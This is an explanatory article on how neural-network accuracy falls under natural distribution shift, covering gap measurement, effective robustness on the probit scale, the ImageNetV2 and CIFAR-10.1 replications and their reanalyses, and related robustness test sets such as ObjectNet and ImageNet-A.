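# Measured accuracy loss of neural networks under natural distribution shift

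## What natural distribution shift is and how its cost in accuracy is measured

Distribution shift is a difference between the data used to train a machine-learning model and the data on which people later test or use it. A neural network is a program with many numerical parameters, which training adjusts until the outputs fit a set of labelled examples. People usually test a network by holding back some of the labelled examples from training, running the network on them and calculating the share it gets right. That score supports predictions only about more data of the same kind. Networks usually do worse on data that other people collected, or that come from another place or a later year. *Accuracy on the Line* (Miller, Taori and colleagues, 2021) gives everyday examples, such as a kitchen robot that should work in unfamiliar homes and software for reading satellite images that should still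 work next year.

Researchers disagree about how far large models with broad training escape this loss. These models score higher on unfamiliar data, but they also score higher on familiar data, and a model that improves at everything tends to lose fewer points everywhere. Distinguishing this general improvement from greater robustness to shift requires careful definitions.

### The basic terms

A natural distribution shift arises from collecting real data in a different place, at a later time or by a different method. Suppose a national park trains a network to name the animal in photographs from its automatic cameras, which are all in one valley. The park then puts cameras in a second valley, where the light, backgrounds and angles are different. The shift between the two sets of photographs is natural. If the park had instead blurred its old photographs or added digital noise to them,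 the shift would be synthetic, because it would come from altering existing examples.

The distinction matters because robustness to synthetic shifts is at best a weak predictor of robustness to natural ones. Taori, Dave and colleagues (2020) found this in *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification*, where they ran 204 image classifiers under 213 test conditions.

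Suppose the park's network correctly names 86% of the held-out photographs from the old valley and 77% of those from the new one. The 86% is its in-distribution (ID) accuracy, which is accuracy on held-out data from a reference distribution, usually the one that the task's training set came from. The 77% is its out-of-distribution (OOD) accuracy, which is accuracy on data from the shifted distribution. The gap is ID accuracy minus OOD accuracy, which is 9 percentage points here.

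The park could start with a network that a company has already trained on hundreds of millions of captioned web pictures. Pretraining is this kind of training on a large, broad dataset before any training for the task at hand. If the park continues the training on its own labelled photographs, it fine-tunes the network. It can instead use the network zero-shot, meaning without any training on the task's data, by typing in a list of species and having the network pick the name that best fits each picture. OpenAI's CLIP model made zero-shot use popular. CLIP learned from 400 million images and the unstructured text that accompanied them on the web, according to Fang, Ilharco and colleagues (2022) in *Data Determines Distributional Robustness in Contrastive Language Image Pre-training (CLIP)*.

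### Which ID score to subtract from

The size of the gap depends on which ID score the out-of-distribution score is subtracted from. *WILDS* (Koh, Sagawa and colleagues, 2021), a collection of ten datasets with natural shifts, calls this choice the crux of measuring how much a shift lowers performance.

Researchers usually train a model on the old distribution, test it on held-out data from that distribution and on the new data, and subtract the second accuracy from the first. Koh and colleagues call this comparison train-to-train. It takes little work because it needs only one model and no extra labeled training data. However, the two accuracies come from different tests, and the new test may simply be harder.

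One example is a program that finds the heads of wheat plants in photographs of fields. The training images come from Europe and the test images from North America, and the two differ in wheat varieties, light and growing conditions. Farmers also grow wheat more densely in some regions than in others, and tightly packed heads are harder to detect. If the North American fields are denser, even a detector trained only on North American images would score low there. Subtracting the North American score from the European one would then overstate the loss caused by the shift, because part of the difference comes from the density of the wheat.

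The remedy is to keep the test images the same and change the training data. Ideally, one would train a second model entirely on the new distribution and compare it with the first on the same new images. That requires as much labelled data from the new distribution as from the old, which Koh and colleagues did not have for any of their ten datasets. They instead trained the second model on a mixture of old and new data, a compromise called mixed-to-test. Both models are still tested on the same new images, so dense wheat lowers both scores and has little effect on the difference between them. On the wheat photographs, the detector trained on the mixture reached 63.3% and the one trained only on old data reached 49.6%, a gap of 13.7 points that crowding in the test images cannot explain.

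Training on a mixture requires someone to label a good deal of data from the new distribution, and a user who can do that has already half solved the problem. The mixture-trained model also has to fit both distributions at once and may do slightly worse on the new one than a model trained only on it, so the measured gap is, if anything, too small. Koh and colleagues tuned their models on separate shifted data, which slightly lowered ID accuracy and so also reduces the measured gap across the whole collection.

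The train-to-train comparison is not always misleading. The camera-trap data in the same collection come from 323 cameras, which Koh and colleagues divided at random between training and test. There is therefore little reason to think the test cameras are harder than the rest, and they considered the simpler comparison sufficient. In datasets made up of many small subgroups, no single subgroup had enough examples to train on, so they compared a model's score on its worst subgroups with its average score, which also does not control for difficulty.

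Human performance offers another check for ImageNet, a standard collection of web photographs in 1,000 classes. Taori and colleagues cite an experiment in which people did about equally well on the original test images and on ImageNetV2, a later attempt to collect a matching set. They infer that an ideal classifier should show no substantial gap. This is a looser control than a mixture-trained model, because pictures can be harder for a network without being harder for a person. It also compares the network with a good human observer rather than with the same kind of network trained on better-matched data.

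### What a gap consists of

*Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* (Recht, Roelofs and colleagues, 2019), which introduced ImageNetV2, divides a measured drop in accuracy into three parts. The adaptivity gap is the amount by which the old score may be inflated because researchers have tuned their models against a public test set for years. Sampling error is the effect of which images happened to be included in the new test set. The remainder is the distribution gap, the true change in the model's accuracy between the two sources of data.

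Sampling error is the easiest of these to bound. On a test of 10,000 images, the 95% confidence interval extends at most about 1 percentage point either side of the measured accuracy, and the 99.99% interval at most about 2. The intervals narrow as accuracy approaches 100% and widen on smaller tests. On the 2,000 new images that Recht and colleagues collected for CIFAR-10, a set of small pictures in ten classes, a model that scored 73.1% had an interval from 71.1% to 75.1%. Sampling error therefore cannot explain a ten-point drop on 10,000 images, but it could easily explain a half-point rise. These intervals do not cover variation between training runs, since two copies of a network that start from different random settings can score differently. For this reason, Koh and colleagues trained at least three copies of each model and reported the spread in scores.

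For the distribution gap there is an exact identity, which Nguyen, Bergström and colleagues (2026), in *When to Trust a PFN*, prove in an appendix. Let r be the density ratio of an example, input and label together: how common it is in the new data divided by how common it is in the old. Let e equal 1 where the model errs and 0 where it is right. Then, with the mean running over the old distribution,

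ID accuracy − OOD accuracy = mean of (r − 1) × e.

The model's error rate on the old data is the mean of e. Weighting each old example by r turns the old mix into the new one, so the error rate on the new data is the mean of r × e. Because accuracy is 1 minus the error rate, the loss in accuracy is the new error rate minus the old one, which gives the identity.

In the park example, again with invented figures, 80% of the old photographs were taken by day and 20% at night. The network gets 5% of the day pictures and 50% of the night pictures wrong, so its ID accuracy is 86%. In the second valley, 40% of the pictures were taken at night, but day and night pictures are otherwise like the old ones. Night pictures then have r = 2 and day pictures r = 0.75. The night pictures contribute (2 − 1) × 0.20 × 0.50, or 10 points, to the gap, and the day pictures contribute (0.75 − 1) × 0.80 × 0.05, or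 −1 point. The gap is therefore 9 points, and OOD accuracy is 77%.

If the same fifth of the photographs moves the other way, so that the new cameras take no night pictures, accuracy rises to 95% and the gap is −9 points. If a fifth of the photographs moves from spring to autumn instead, and errors are equally common in both seasons, the gap is zero. All three shifts have the same size, 20%, when measured by total variation distance, a common measure that gives the share of the data one would have to exchange to turn one distribution into the other. Classical theory, as Miller and colleagues summarise it, bounds the difference between the two accuracies by a distance of this kind. The bound holds in all three cases but is the same for each, even though the gaps differ, because the gap depends on whether the shift moves data into the region where the model makes mistakes.

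The same spread appears in real data. Nguyen and colleagues measured accuracy changes on 14 datasets for networks that classify rows of a table. On Covertype, where the task is to predict forest type and the shift is in elevation, accuracy fell by 83.5 points. On the Adult Income data it rose by 9.4 points. They attribute the rise to the female subgroup having fewer high earners, which makes a guess of "low income" right more often. An alarm that reacts to unfamiliar-looking inputs can therefore go off over a harmless shift, as their own detector did on bank-marketing and diabetes data.

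Since e depends on the model, the same shift lowers accuracy more for some models than for others, and a model can have a smaller gap just because it makes fewer errors overall. If a better network halved the park's error rates on both day and night pictures, it would score 93% in the old valley and 88.5% in the new one, and its gap would shrink from 9 points to 4.5. It would still be ten times as likely to get a night picture wrong as a day picture, the same ratio as before.

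The identity holds only if everything in the new data has some counterpart in the old. If the second valley is home to a species that never appeared in the first, r would require a division by zero, and reweighting old results cannot show how the network will do on that animal, so the network has to be tested on it. *Diagnosing Model Performance Under Distribution Shift* (2023) splits a change in performance into three terms: a larger share of hard but familiar examples, a changed relation between inputs and labels, and poor results on examples that were rare or absent in training. The last term covers the new species, and the first covers the night pictures. The second would apply if the staff of one valley wrote "deer" where their colleagues in the other wrote "elk". *Who experiences large model decay and why?* (2025) starts from a simpler split between a changed mix of inputs and a changed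 relation between inputs and outcomes, then looks for subgroups with a large loss from either.

### The probit scale and effective robustness

Most of the argument about robustness rests on comparing many models, and raw OOD accuracy is a poor guide for that. Taori and colleagues give an example in which one model scores 80% on the standard test and 75% on the shifted one, while a second scores 90% and 76%. The second model is one point more accurate on the shifted data, but its accuracy fell 14 points, compared with 5 for the first. Ranking by OOD accuracy alone favors the second model because it does better on the standard test.

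One can plot each model as a dot, with ID accuracy on the horizontal axis and OOD accuracy on the vertical. On many shifts the dots fall close to a straight line, a pattern that Miller and colleagues named "accuracy on the line". The line is usually straightest when the axes are stretched near 0% and 100%. Accuracy cannot pass those limits, but a straight line in plain percentages eventually does. The probit scale removes the limits by applying the inverse of the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal (bell) curve to each accuracy. The result is the number of standard deviations from the middle of the curve at which that share of the area lies to the left. An accuracy of 50% becomes 0, 84% becomes about 1 and 97.7% about 2, so going from 84% to 97.7% counts as about the same distance as going from 50% to 84%. Taori and colleagues used the closely related logit scale, which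 has much the same effect.

Suppose ordinary models follow a probit line with slope 1 and intercept −0.4 on a hypothetical shift. One can then predict a model's OOD accuracy by converting its ID accuracy to probits, subtracting 0.4 and converting back.

| ID accuracy | In probits | Minus 0.4 | Predicted OOD accuracy | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.00 | −0.40 | 34.5% | 15.5 |
| 84% | 0.99 | 0.59 | 72.4% | 11.6 |
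| 97.7% | 2.00 | 1.60 | 94.5% | 3.2 |

The gap shrinks from 15.5 points to about 3, and all the models stay on the line. In plain percentages, OOD accuracy rises by about 1.1 points for each point of ID accuracy between the lower two models, and by about 1.6 points between the upper two. Recht and colleagues fitted their lines to plain percentages and also found slopes above 1 on ImageNet and CIFAR-10.

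Effective robustness is the measure that Taori and colleagues proposed for what the line leaves unexplained. They fit a baseline function β to ordinary models, which gives the expected OOD accuracy for any ID accuracy, and define

effective robustness = OOD accuracy − β(ID accuracy).

A model on the line has an effective robustness of zero. On the invented shift, a model with 84% ID accuracy and 78% OOD accuracy is above the line, with an effective robustness of 78 − 72.4 = 5.6 points.

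If the new test is harder for every model, as with the dense wheat, the extra difficulty also lowers the baseline models' accuracy, so the line already includes it. Effective robustness can therefore be informative even when only a train-to-train comparison is available, as long as the models share the same two tests. However, it cannot separate the part of the line's drop that comes from the shift from the part that comes from difficulty.

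This measure also has limits. A model with higher ID accuracy has less room to rise above the line. The invented line is 27.6 points below a perfect OOD score at 84% ID accuracy but only 5.5 points below at 97.7%, so the same number of points above the line is not equivalent at the two accuracies. When the dots scatter widely, the line is not a meaningful baseline. Researchers also disagree about which data should be used to measure ID accuracy for a model pretrained on other data.

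A model with a positive value may still not be useful, because an intervention can raise a model above the line while lowering its accuracy on both tests. Taori and colleagues saw this on a test built from neighbouring video frames. Models with adversarial training, which prepares a network for tiny perturbations designed to fool it, were on average 6.7 points above the line. But ResNet-50 networks (a common design) with that training scored on average 8.5 points lower on the shifted frames than their counterparts without it. Taori and colleagues call this comparison between counterparts relative robustness, and they say a worthwhile intervention should be positive on both measures.

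### Two meanings of closing the gap

"Closing the gap" can mean reducing the difference in points between ID and OOD accuracy, or it can mean rising above the line, with higher OOD accuracy than ordinary models of the same ID accuracy. On the invented shift, the model with the smaller gap is not the one above the line. The model at 97.7% ID and 94.5% OOD accuracy has a gap of 3.2 points and no effective robustness, while the one at 84% and 78% has a gap of 6 points and an effective robustness of 5.6. The first is the better model to deploy on that data because it is right far more often. The second is more interesting to someone studying whether a training method helps with shift beyond raising accuracy in general.

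A bad model can also have a small gap. *ControlledShifts* (2026), a benchmark for predicting trajectories, notes that a weak predictor may degrade little because it "had little to lose". It therefore compares each predictor with a naive baseline to measure quality, and with the same predictor trained without the shift to measure stability.

*What Does Attention Transfer Transfer?* (2026) uses "effective robustness" in a different sense, to mean OOD accuracy divided by ID accuracy. By that formula, the three models in the table score 0.69, 0.86 and 0.97, though all of them sit exactly on the line and have an effective robustness of zero in the original sense. Like the gap, this ratio changes with general accuracy, rising as the gap falls.

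The distinction has mattered most for CLIP. Fang and colleagues report that most ImageNet models lose about 12 points on ImageNetV2, while CLIP models lose only about 6. CLIP models also lie above the line of ImageNet-trained models, with higher accuracy on the shifted images than their ImageNet accuracy predicts. This is stronger evidence of robustness than the smaller drop, which a model on the line could also achieve by having higher ImageNet accuracy.

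## How far accuracy falls on new ImageNet and CIFAR-10 test sets

Recht and colleagues measured the 12-point loss on ImageNetV2 in an experiment published in 2019. The networks they tested are old, so their scores don't show how well image software works today. Researchers still use the experiment's test set, and the line fitted to its models' accuracies on the original and new images, to judge newer models.

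Researchers worried that almost ten years of tuning models on the same public test images might have inflated the scores, a form of overfitting. One way to check is to build a second test set by the same steps as the first and compare the models' scores on the two.

### Building the new test sets

The makers of CIFAR-10 took its pictures from Tiny Images, a collection of 80 million web pictures of 32 by 32 pixels, filed under about 75,000 keywords. Paid students picked suitable pictures and researchers checked their choices. Recht and colleagues drew new pictures from Tiny Images and divided the work in the same way. One author picked about 9,000 candidates while looking at the existing CIFAR-10 pictures for each keyword, and a second author removed the unclear ones. They also matched the mix of keywords within each class. The most common keyword under "airplane", for example, is "stealth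 bomber", so a new set full of airliners would have been a different test. After removing near-copies of old images, they had 2,000 new pictures, now called CIFAR-10.1.

The new ImageNet test set is modelled on the original validation set, 50,000 labelled photographs on which most papers report their scores. Nearly all of these came from the photo-sharing site Flickr, so the new candidates also came from Flickr and from a similar period. Workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website that pays people for small tasks, saw a grid of 48 pictures with the definition of a class and ticked the pictures that showed that class. At least ten workers saw each picture. The share who ticked it is its selection frequency, a rough measure of how clearly the picture shows the class.

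Recht and colleagues mixed some of the original validation images into the grids, so the same workers produced selection frequencies for old and new images. They then drew ten new images for each of the 1,000 classes, 10,000 in total, so that the old and new selection frequencies had matching distributions. For example, if 40% of the old goldfish images had a frequency between 0.6 and 0.8, then so did four of the ten new ones.

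### The size of the drop

The models tested on both new sets spanned about a decade of research and included some that predate deep networks. Every model lost accuracy, roughly 11 to 14 percentage points on ImageNet and 3 to 15 on CIFAR-10.

| Dataset | Model | Old test | New test | Drop in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | AlexNet (2012) | 56.5% | 44.0% | 12.5 |
| ImageNet | ResNet-152 | 78.3% | 67.0% | 11.3 |
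| ImageNet | PNASNet, best on the old test | 82.9% | 72.2% | 10.7 |
| CIFAR-10 | Random image filters, weakest | 83.3% | 67.9% | 15.4 |
| CIFAR-10 | ResNet-110 | 93.5% | 85.2% | 8.3 |
| CIFAR-10 | PyramidNet with AutoAugment, best | 98.4% | 95.5% | 2.9 |

With five guesses per picture, the best ImageNet network's accuracy fell from 96% on the original test set to 90% on the new one. The ImageNet competition winners reached 89% on that measure in 2013 and 93% in 2014, so Recht and colleagues equated the loss with about five years of progress.

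In plain percentages, two straight lines summarise the results well:

ImageNet: new accuracy = 1.11 × old accuracy − 20.2

CIFAR-10: new accuracy = 1.69 × old accuracy − 72.7

For ResNet-152, the first fitted line predicts 1.11 × 78.3 − 20.2 = 66.7%, and the measured score was 67.0%. For AlexNet, it predicts 42.5%, and the measured score was 44.0%, so the fit is a little worse at the low end. The same formula predicts that a model scoring 100% on the original test set would get only 90.8% on the new one. Recht and colleagues found a better fit on the probit scale.

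Both slopes are greater than 1, so the gap shrinks as models improve. On ImageNet, a ten-point gain on the old test narrows the gap by only 1.1 points, which is why five or six years of better networks changed it so little. On CIFAR-10, the same gain narrows it by 6.9 points. The 95% interval for the slope is 1.07 to 1.19 on ImageNet and 1.63 to 1.76 on CIFAR-10, so neither includes 1.

### Whether the models had overfitted to the old tests

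Recht and colleagues divide a drop in accuracy into sampling error, an adaptivity gap and a distribution gap. Sampling error is too small to matter here. The adaptivity gap is the overfitting in question, and we need scores from a long series of models to separate it from the distribution gap.

The fitted slopes of new accuracy against old accuracy were above 1. If repeated tuning on the same test images had inflated the scores, the slopes should have been below 1. Later models came out of more rounds of tuning, so their scores should have been inflated most, and part of each gain on the old test should have disappeared on the new one. In an extreme case, new accuracy would have stopped rising while old accuracy kept rising. The ranking also hardly changed, and none of the 34 models on CIFAR-10 moved by more than four places.

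This rules out the worst kind of overfitting but not every kind. Recht and colleagues concede that tuning could have inflated all scores by about the same amount, which would neither change the models' order nor lower the slope. Testing for this would require images from the original collection that someone had kept hidden for years, and they knew of none for either dataset.

They are also unsure why so much tuning did so little harm. Researchers may in effect follow a procedure called the Ladder, which limits how much people can learn about a test set by using it. Or the networks people train may be so alike that choosing among them on a particular set of images gains little. The evidence does not favour either explanation.

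CIFAR-10 is small enough for retraining, and Recht and colleagues used it to check several simpler causes:

- About 8% of the old test images were near-copies of other CIFAR-10 images, and most models got almost all of these right. For a model with 93% accuracy, 0.92 × *a* + 0.08 × 1 = 0.93, where *a* is its accuracy on the remaining images. That gives *a* = 92.4%, so the copies had added only 0.6 points.
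- A new search over training settings raised one network's accuracy on the new test from 85.3% to 85.8%.
- Swapping the old test set for held-out parts of the training set left three networks' scores about where they were, so the old test images were not unusually easy for their source.
- Adding half of the new test set to the training data raised accuracy on the other half from 84.9% to between 85.1% and 85.4%.

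They also trained networks to tell old test pictures from new ones. The best was right 53.1% of the time, which is hard to distinguish from guessing. Any difference between the two sets is therefore subtle, or at least too hard to learn from the 3,200 pictures they had for this task.

### Whether the new images are harder

If overfitting is not the cause, the new pictures may be harder. Recht and colleagues tested this on ImageNet by drawing two more sets from the same Flickr candidates. One contained pictures that at least 70% of workers had selected, and the other contained the ten most-selected pictures in each class. Average accuracy fell 11.8 points on the matched set, which had an average selection frequency of 0.73, and 3.2 points on the 70% set, which averaged 0.85. On the most-selected pictures, which averaged 0.93, accuracy was 2.1 points higher than on the original test set.

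All three test sets contain correctly labelled pictures from the same source and differ only in the final filter. Changing that filter moved accuracy by about 14 points, roughly the gap between the weakest and strongest convolutional networks (the standard design of the period) published after AlexNet. Models can therefore match their old scores on new pictures if those pictures are easy enough.

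A simple model shows how added difficulty could produce the pattern in the results. Give each picture a difficulty τ and each network a skill *s*, and suppose that the network gets the picture right with probability Φ(*s* − τ), where Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal curve. If difficulty on a test set follows a normal distribution with mean μ and variance σ², the network's accuracy on that set works out as

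accuracy = Φ((*s* − μ) / √(σ² + 1)).

In probits, accuracy is then (*s* − μ) / √(σ² + 1), which is linear in skill. Because this holds on both test sets, each network's new accuracy in probits is also a linear function of its old one. The slope is √(σ₁² + 1) / √(σ₂² + 1) and the intercept is (μ₁ − μ₂) / √(σ₂² + 1), where subscript 1 refers to the old set and 2 to the new.

Suppose image difficulty has σ = 1 in both test sets and the new set is harder by 0.5 on average. The line then has a slope of 1 and an intercept of −0.35. A network with 84% accuracy on the old test drops to about 74%, and one with 50% drops to about 36%. The networks keep their order and stay on one line, even though the only change is that the images are harder. Recht and colleagues offer this as an illustration and do not claim it is the true explanation.

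It is unclear why accuracy fell by almost 12 points on the matched set, which was supposed to be as easy as the original. The matched set's average selection frequency was slightly higher, at 0.73 against 0.71.

### Noise in the matching step

Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2020), in *Identifying Statistical Bias in Dataset Replication*, traced most of the unexplained accuracy drop to how the new test set was matched to the original. They compare the problem to matching a pile of fair coins to a pile of trick coins that always land heads. Someone flips every coin ten times and keeps only the fair coins that land heads all ten times. Those fair coins now have the same record as the trick coins, but on the next ten flips they will land heads about half the time.

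A picture's selection frequency is also noisy because it is based on ten workers' ticks. The Flickr candidates included many unclear pictures, and some of these got a high selection frequency by luck. The ImageNet pictures had already passed a strict filter years earlier, so a high selection frequency for one of them was more likely to be accurate. New pictures therefore tend to be less clear than the old ones with the same selection frequency.

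Engstrom and colleagues give a formula for a simplified case. They assume that true selection frequencies follow a beta distribution (a flexible family of curves between 0 and 1), with parameters α and β in the Flickr pool and α + 1 and β in ImageNet. After matching with *n* workers per picture, a share *n* / (*n* + α + β) of the new set follows the ImageNet distribution and the rest resembles the unfiltered pool. With α = β = 2, 29% of the new set is effectively unfiltered with ten workers and 9% with forty, and the share stays above zero for any finite number of workers.

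To test whether this had happened, Engstrom and colleagues mixed old and new pictures in grids and showed each picture to forty new workers. On average, 85.2% of workers ticked an old picture and 80.7% ticked a new one. Both figures are higher than in the first experiment, probably because Engstrom and colleagues hired workers with better records, but in that experiment the new pictures had scored higher than the old. The raw data from 2019 contain the same bias. When Engstrom and colleagues redid the matching using five workers' ticks per picture instead of the ten Recht and colleagues had used, the networks' accuracy loss grew from 12 points to 14, as one would expect if noise were causing it.

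They then estimated what the loss would have been with properly matched pictures. Reweighting the new pictures by the forty-worker readings cut the average loss from 11.7 points to 5.7. Forty readings still contain some noise, so they corrected for it in two ways. The jackknife, a standard way to estimate bias by leaving out one observation at a time, gave 4.6 points. Fitting curves to the underlying true frequencies gave 3.6 points, plus or minus 1.5. By that last estimate, about 8 of the nearly 12 points came from pictures that were less clear than recorded.

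The 3.6-point estimate depends on the choice of curves, although Engstrom and colleagues got similar results when they varied the number of free parameters. It may also be too high because they did not model how some workers select images more readily than others, which would probably explain more of the drop. The original images had also been approved by both an earlier and a later group of workers, whose standards may have differed slightly, while the new images had been approved only by the later group.

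The correction slightly weakens the case against overfitting. It lowers the slope on ImageNet from 1.13 to 1.01 (±0.09). Gains on the old test set still carry over in full, so there is no sign that later models were more overfitted than earlier ones. But a constant amount of overfitting would also produce a slope near 1 with a small constant loss, and Engstrom and colleagues say their method cannot distinguish that from a real shift.

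### Pictures with more than one right answer

Besides selection frequency, the two ImageNet sets might differ in how many pictures show objects from several classes. Many photographs do, but ImageNet counts only one class as correct for each. A network that answers "screen" for a photograph labelled "desk" gets no credit, even if the photograph shows both. If the new set had more such pictures, some of the drop in accuracy would be an artifact of scoring.

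Anzaku, Mousavi and colleagues (2024), in *The Impact of the Single-Label Assumption in Image Recognition Benchmarking*, argue that this is largely what happened. The 315 networks they tested lost about 6 to 14 points on ImageNetV2 under ordinary scoring. When any valid class counted as correct, the networks lost 0 to 11 points, and 78 of them lost less than 1. On a third score, which also measures whether a network finds all the classes in a picture, they lost 0 to 6 points. That score is harder to interpret because it gives the 161 old pictures with five labels as much total weight as the 39,394 with one.

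The larger difficulty is that Anzaku and colleagues took the extra labels for the old pictures from one project and those for the new pictures from another, *Leveraging Human-Machine Interactions for Computer Vision Dataset Quality Enhancement* (2024). In the second project, 23.85% of the pictures have two labels and 24.03% have more than two, so nearly half have several, compared with about 16% of the old pictures. A threefold difference would be odd for two sets collected from the same website with the same queries and instructions. Part of it is probably because the second project accepted labels more freely, which raises scores on the new pictures only.

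Shankar, Roelofs and colleagues (2020), in *Evaluating Machine Accuracy on ImageNet*, avoided this problem by having the same people judge both sets. They collected the 182,597 distinct answers that 72 networks had given on 40,683 old and new pictures, and three of them spent three months marking each answer right or wrong. They wrote a 400-page guide to the classes and consulted a dog-show judge about the breeds. Anzaku and colleagues cite the study as finding that, in a sample of 1,000 pictures from each set, 30.0% of the old pictures and 34.4% of the new ones had several valid labels, a far smaller difference than that between 16% and 48%.

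Scored this way, every network still lost between 5 and 8 points, so multiple labels explain only part of the original drop. The mismatched labels are probably a large part of why Anzaku and colleagues found that the drop nearly disappeared for some networks. Subtracting both corrections from the original 12 points could remove some points twice, because workers may tick cluttered pictures less often.

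### How people do on the same pictures

The same study measured human accuracy. Five people, all authors of the paper, practised only on original ImageNet pictures that were not in the test. Each then labelled 1,000 pictures from the original ImageNet and 1,000 from ImageNetV2, in random order, over 28 days. They could consult the guide and 100 training examples per class, and took a median of 26 seconds per picture.

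Between the old and new test sets, the five people's changes in accuracy ranged from a loss of 0.9 percentage points to a gain of 0.5. The best network in the comparison, which was trained on a billion Instagram pictures before ImageNet, fell from 95.5% to 89.6%. The least accurate person scored well below that network on the old pictures, at 91.9%, but above it on the new ones, at 91.1%.

People and networks also got different pictures wrong. All five people misclassified the same ten pictures, nine of which showed dogs. The 27 pictures that every network got wrong were mostly of ordinary objects, such as a cup and a nail. On the 590 classes of inanimate objects, one person scored 99.1% on the original pictures and 99.8% on the new ones, while the best network scored 95.0% and 89.1%.

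Five authors are a small and unusual sample. Three of them had reviewed the test images earlier and might have remembered some, even though they waited six months before starting their training. The other two had never seen the images, and they lost 0.9 and 0.7 points, about as much as the other three. With 1,000 images per set, each score is uncertain by one or two points, so a small human loss is possible, but one of 5 to 8 points is not.

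The human evidence for CIFAR-10 is more limited but consistent with this. Recht and colleagues asked nine graduate students to label the images that the most networks had misclassified, 500 from the old test set and 115 from the new one. On average, the students' accuracy was 0.8 percentage points higher on the new images.

The reanalysis by Engstrom and colleagues showed that the new ImageNet pictures are less clear to hurried workers who tick boxes in a grid, and that this accounts for most of the networks' loss of accuracy. The 2019 experiment therefore did not quite reproduce ImageNet faithfully, and the networks look less fragile as a result. But the new pictures are no harder for a trained person with time to look, and the less clear ones still show what their labels say. So even allowing for the reanalysis, the networks recognised objects less reliably than people did.

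Humans no longer lead on the old pictures. *When does dough become a bagel?*, a later study of ImageNet errors, reports that the best models had passed 97% on a subset with multiple labels, about the same as the best person's score in 2020. Nearly half of the models' supposed mistakes were valid answers. The study covers only the original ImageNet, so it does not show whether the loss on new pictures also shrank.

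### Test sets that change more on purpose

ImageNetV2 was an attempt to change nothing. Other researchers built tests for ImageNet classes in which some aspect of the pictures is deliberately different.

Barbu, Mayo and colleagues built ObjectNet to test how much networks rely on objects appearing in their usual places and positions. They had Mechanical Turk workers photograph objects with a phone app, with the background, rotation and camera angle varied at random, so a chair might lie on its side. The abstract of *ObjectNet* reports a 40 to 45% drop in accuracy compared with other benchmarks. ObjectNet shares 113 classes with ImageNet, and these contain 18,574 pictures, according to *Complementary datasets to COCO for object detection* (2022). The dataset's licence forbids fine-tuning models on it.

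*ObjectNet Dataset* (2020) argues that this figure mixes two tasks. The networks were built to name a single object, but Barbu and colleagues tested them on whole scenes containing several objects. Some of the loss may therefore come from networks correctly naming an object other than the labelled one, much as in the example of the desk and the screen.

Two more image sets, ImageNet-Sketch and ImageNet-R, test whether a network trained mostly on photographs recognises shapes without the usual colours and textures. For ImageNet-Sketch, Wang, Ge and colleagues (2019) searched the web for "sketch of" followed by each class name and kept 50 black-and-white drawings for each of the 1,000 classes. *The Many Faces of Robustness* (Hendrycks, Basart and colleagues, 2021) describes ImageNet-R, which contains 30,000 paintings, cartoons, toys, embroideries and other renditions of 200 classes.

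The video tests involve a much smaller change. In *Do Image Classifiers Generalize Across Time?* (2019), Shankar, Dave and colleagues took single frames from two video collections, ImageNet-Vid and YouTube-BB, and added the neighbouring frames that human reviewers judged to look the same. A group counts as correct only if the network is right on every frame in it. The loss is the network's accuracy on the single frames minus its accuracy on the groups.

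The table shows the accuracy losses of models trained on ImageNet. The first five rows are for one network, ResNet-101, and come from the paper that introduced CLIP (Radford, Kim et al., 2021). The last two rows are medians over many networks.

| Test set | What differs from ImageNet | Accuracy | Loss in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNetV2 | Newly collected photographs | 64.3% | 11.9 |
| ImageNet-R | Art, toys and other renditions | 37.7% | 38.5 |
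| ObjectNet | Random background, rotation and angle | 32.6% | 43.6 |
| ImageNet-Sketch | Black-and-white drawings | 25.2% | 51.0 |
| ImageNet-A | Photographs that another network got wrong | 2.7% | 73.5 |
| ImageNet-Vid-Robust | Worst of several similar video frames | – | 16 |
| YTBB-Robust | Worst of several similar video frames | – | 10 |

ResNet-101 scores 76.2% on ImageNet. The 2019 linear fit between ImageNet and ImageNetV2 accuracy predicts that it will score 64.4% on ImageNetV2, almost exactly its measured result. These figures are also dated, since the network was designed in 2015 and models with broader pretraining score far higher on several of these tests.

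The losses in the table are not all comparable. The 76.2% is for all 1,000 ImageNet classes, but ImageNet-R, ObjectNet and ImageNet-A cover only some of them. Fewer classes are easier to tell apart, so the table understates the losses on these three sets. Hendrycks, Basart and colleagues made the fairer comparison for a smaller network, ResNet-50, which scored 92.1% on ordinary ImageNet photographs of the 200 ImageNet-R classes and 36.1% on ImageNet-R itself, a loss of 56 points. The video losses overstate the effect of an average shift, because one misclassified frame makes its whole group count as wrong.

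Results on ImageNet-A require more cautious interpretation than results on the other test sets. Hendrycks, Zhao and colleagues, in *Natural Adversarial Examples* (2021), downloaded photographs of 200 classes and discarded those that a ResNet-50 classified correctly. The remaining 7,500 are real, unaltered photographs, but this selection guarantees a very low score for that network and makes one likely for similar networks.

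A hypothetical example shows why this differs from an ordinary shift. Suppose a network classifies 80% of 10,000 photographs correctly, and the 2,000 it got wrong become a new test. Its accuracy on that test is zero, even though the photographs all come from the original set. A second network that is also right on 80% of the original set, but shares only half of the first one's errors, scores 50% on the new test. Since the two networks are equally accurate on the original set, the 50-point difference reflects only how much their errors overlap.

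A loss on ImageNet-A therefore combines the effect of new photographs with the effect of choosing ones that an older network misclassified, and the two cannot be separated using the score alone. A high score shows that a model can handle such photographs, but it is not an estimate of the model's accuracy on photographs that were not filtered this way.

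## The view that accuracy on both distributions rises together

Every network lost accuracy on ImageNetV2, but the networks ranked in nearly the same order as before and their losses followed a straight line. Some researchers think many natural shifts behave this way. On their view, out-of-distribution (OOD) accuracy is close to a function of in-distribution (ID) accuracy, so a network that improves on ID data also improves on OOD data by a predictable amount. They think few changes improve OOD accuracy without also improving ID accuracy. If they are right, someone choosing a model for next year's satellite images should take the one that scores highest on this year's.

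Miller and colleagues state a precise version as a conjecture. For shifts such as CIFAR-10 to CIFAR-10.1 or ImageNet to ImageNetV2, they propose that

OOD accuracy ≈ Φ(slope × Φ⁻¹(ID accuracy) + offset),

to within 1 percentage point. The formula describes a straight line on the probit scale, with Φ converting probits back to accuracies. The slope and offset depend on the shift but not on the model. The conjecture covers any model that someone trains on the original training set by the usual method of reducing its average error there.

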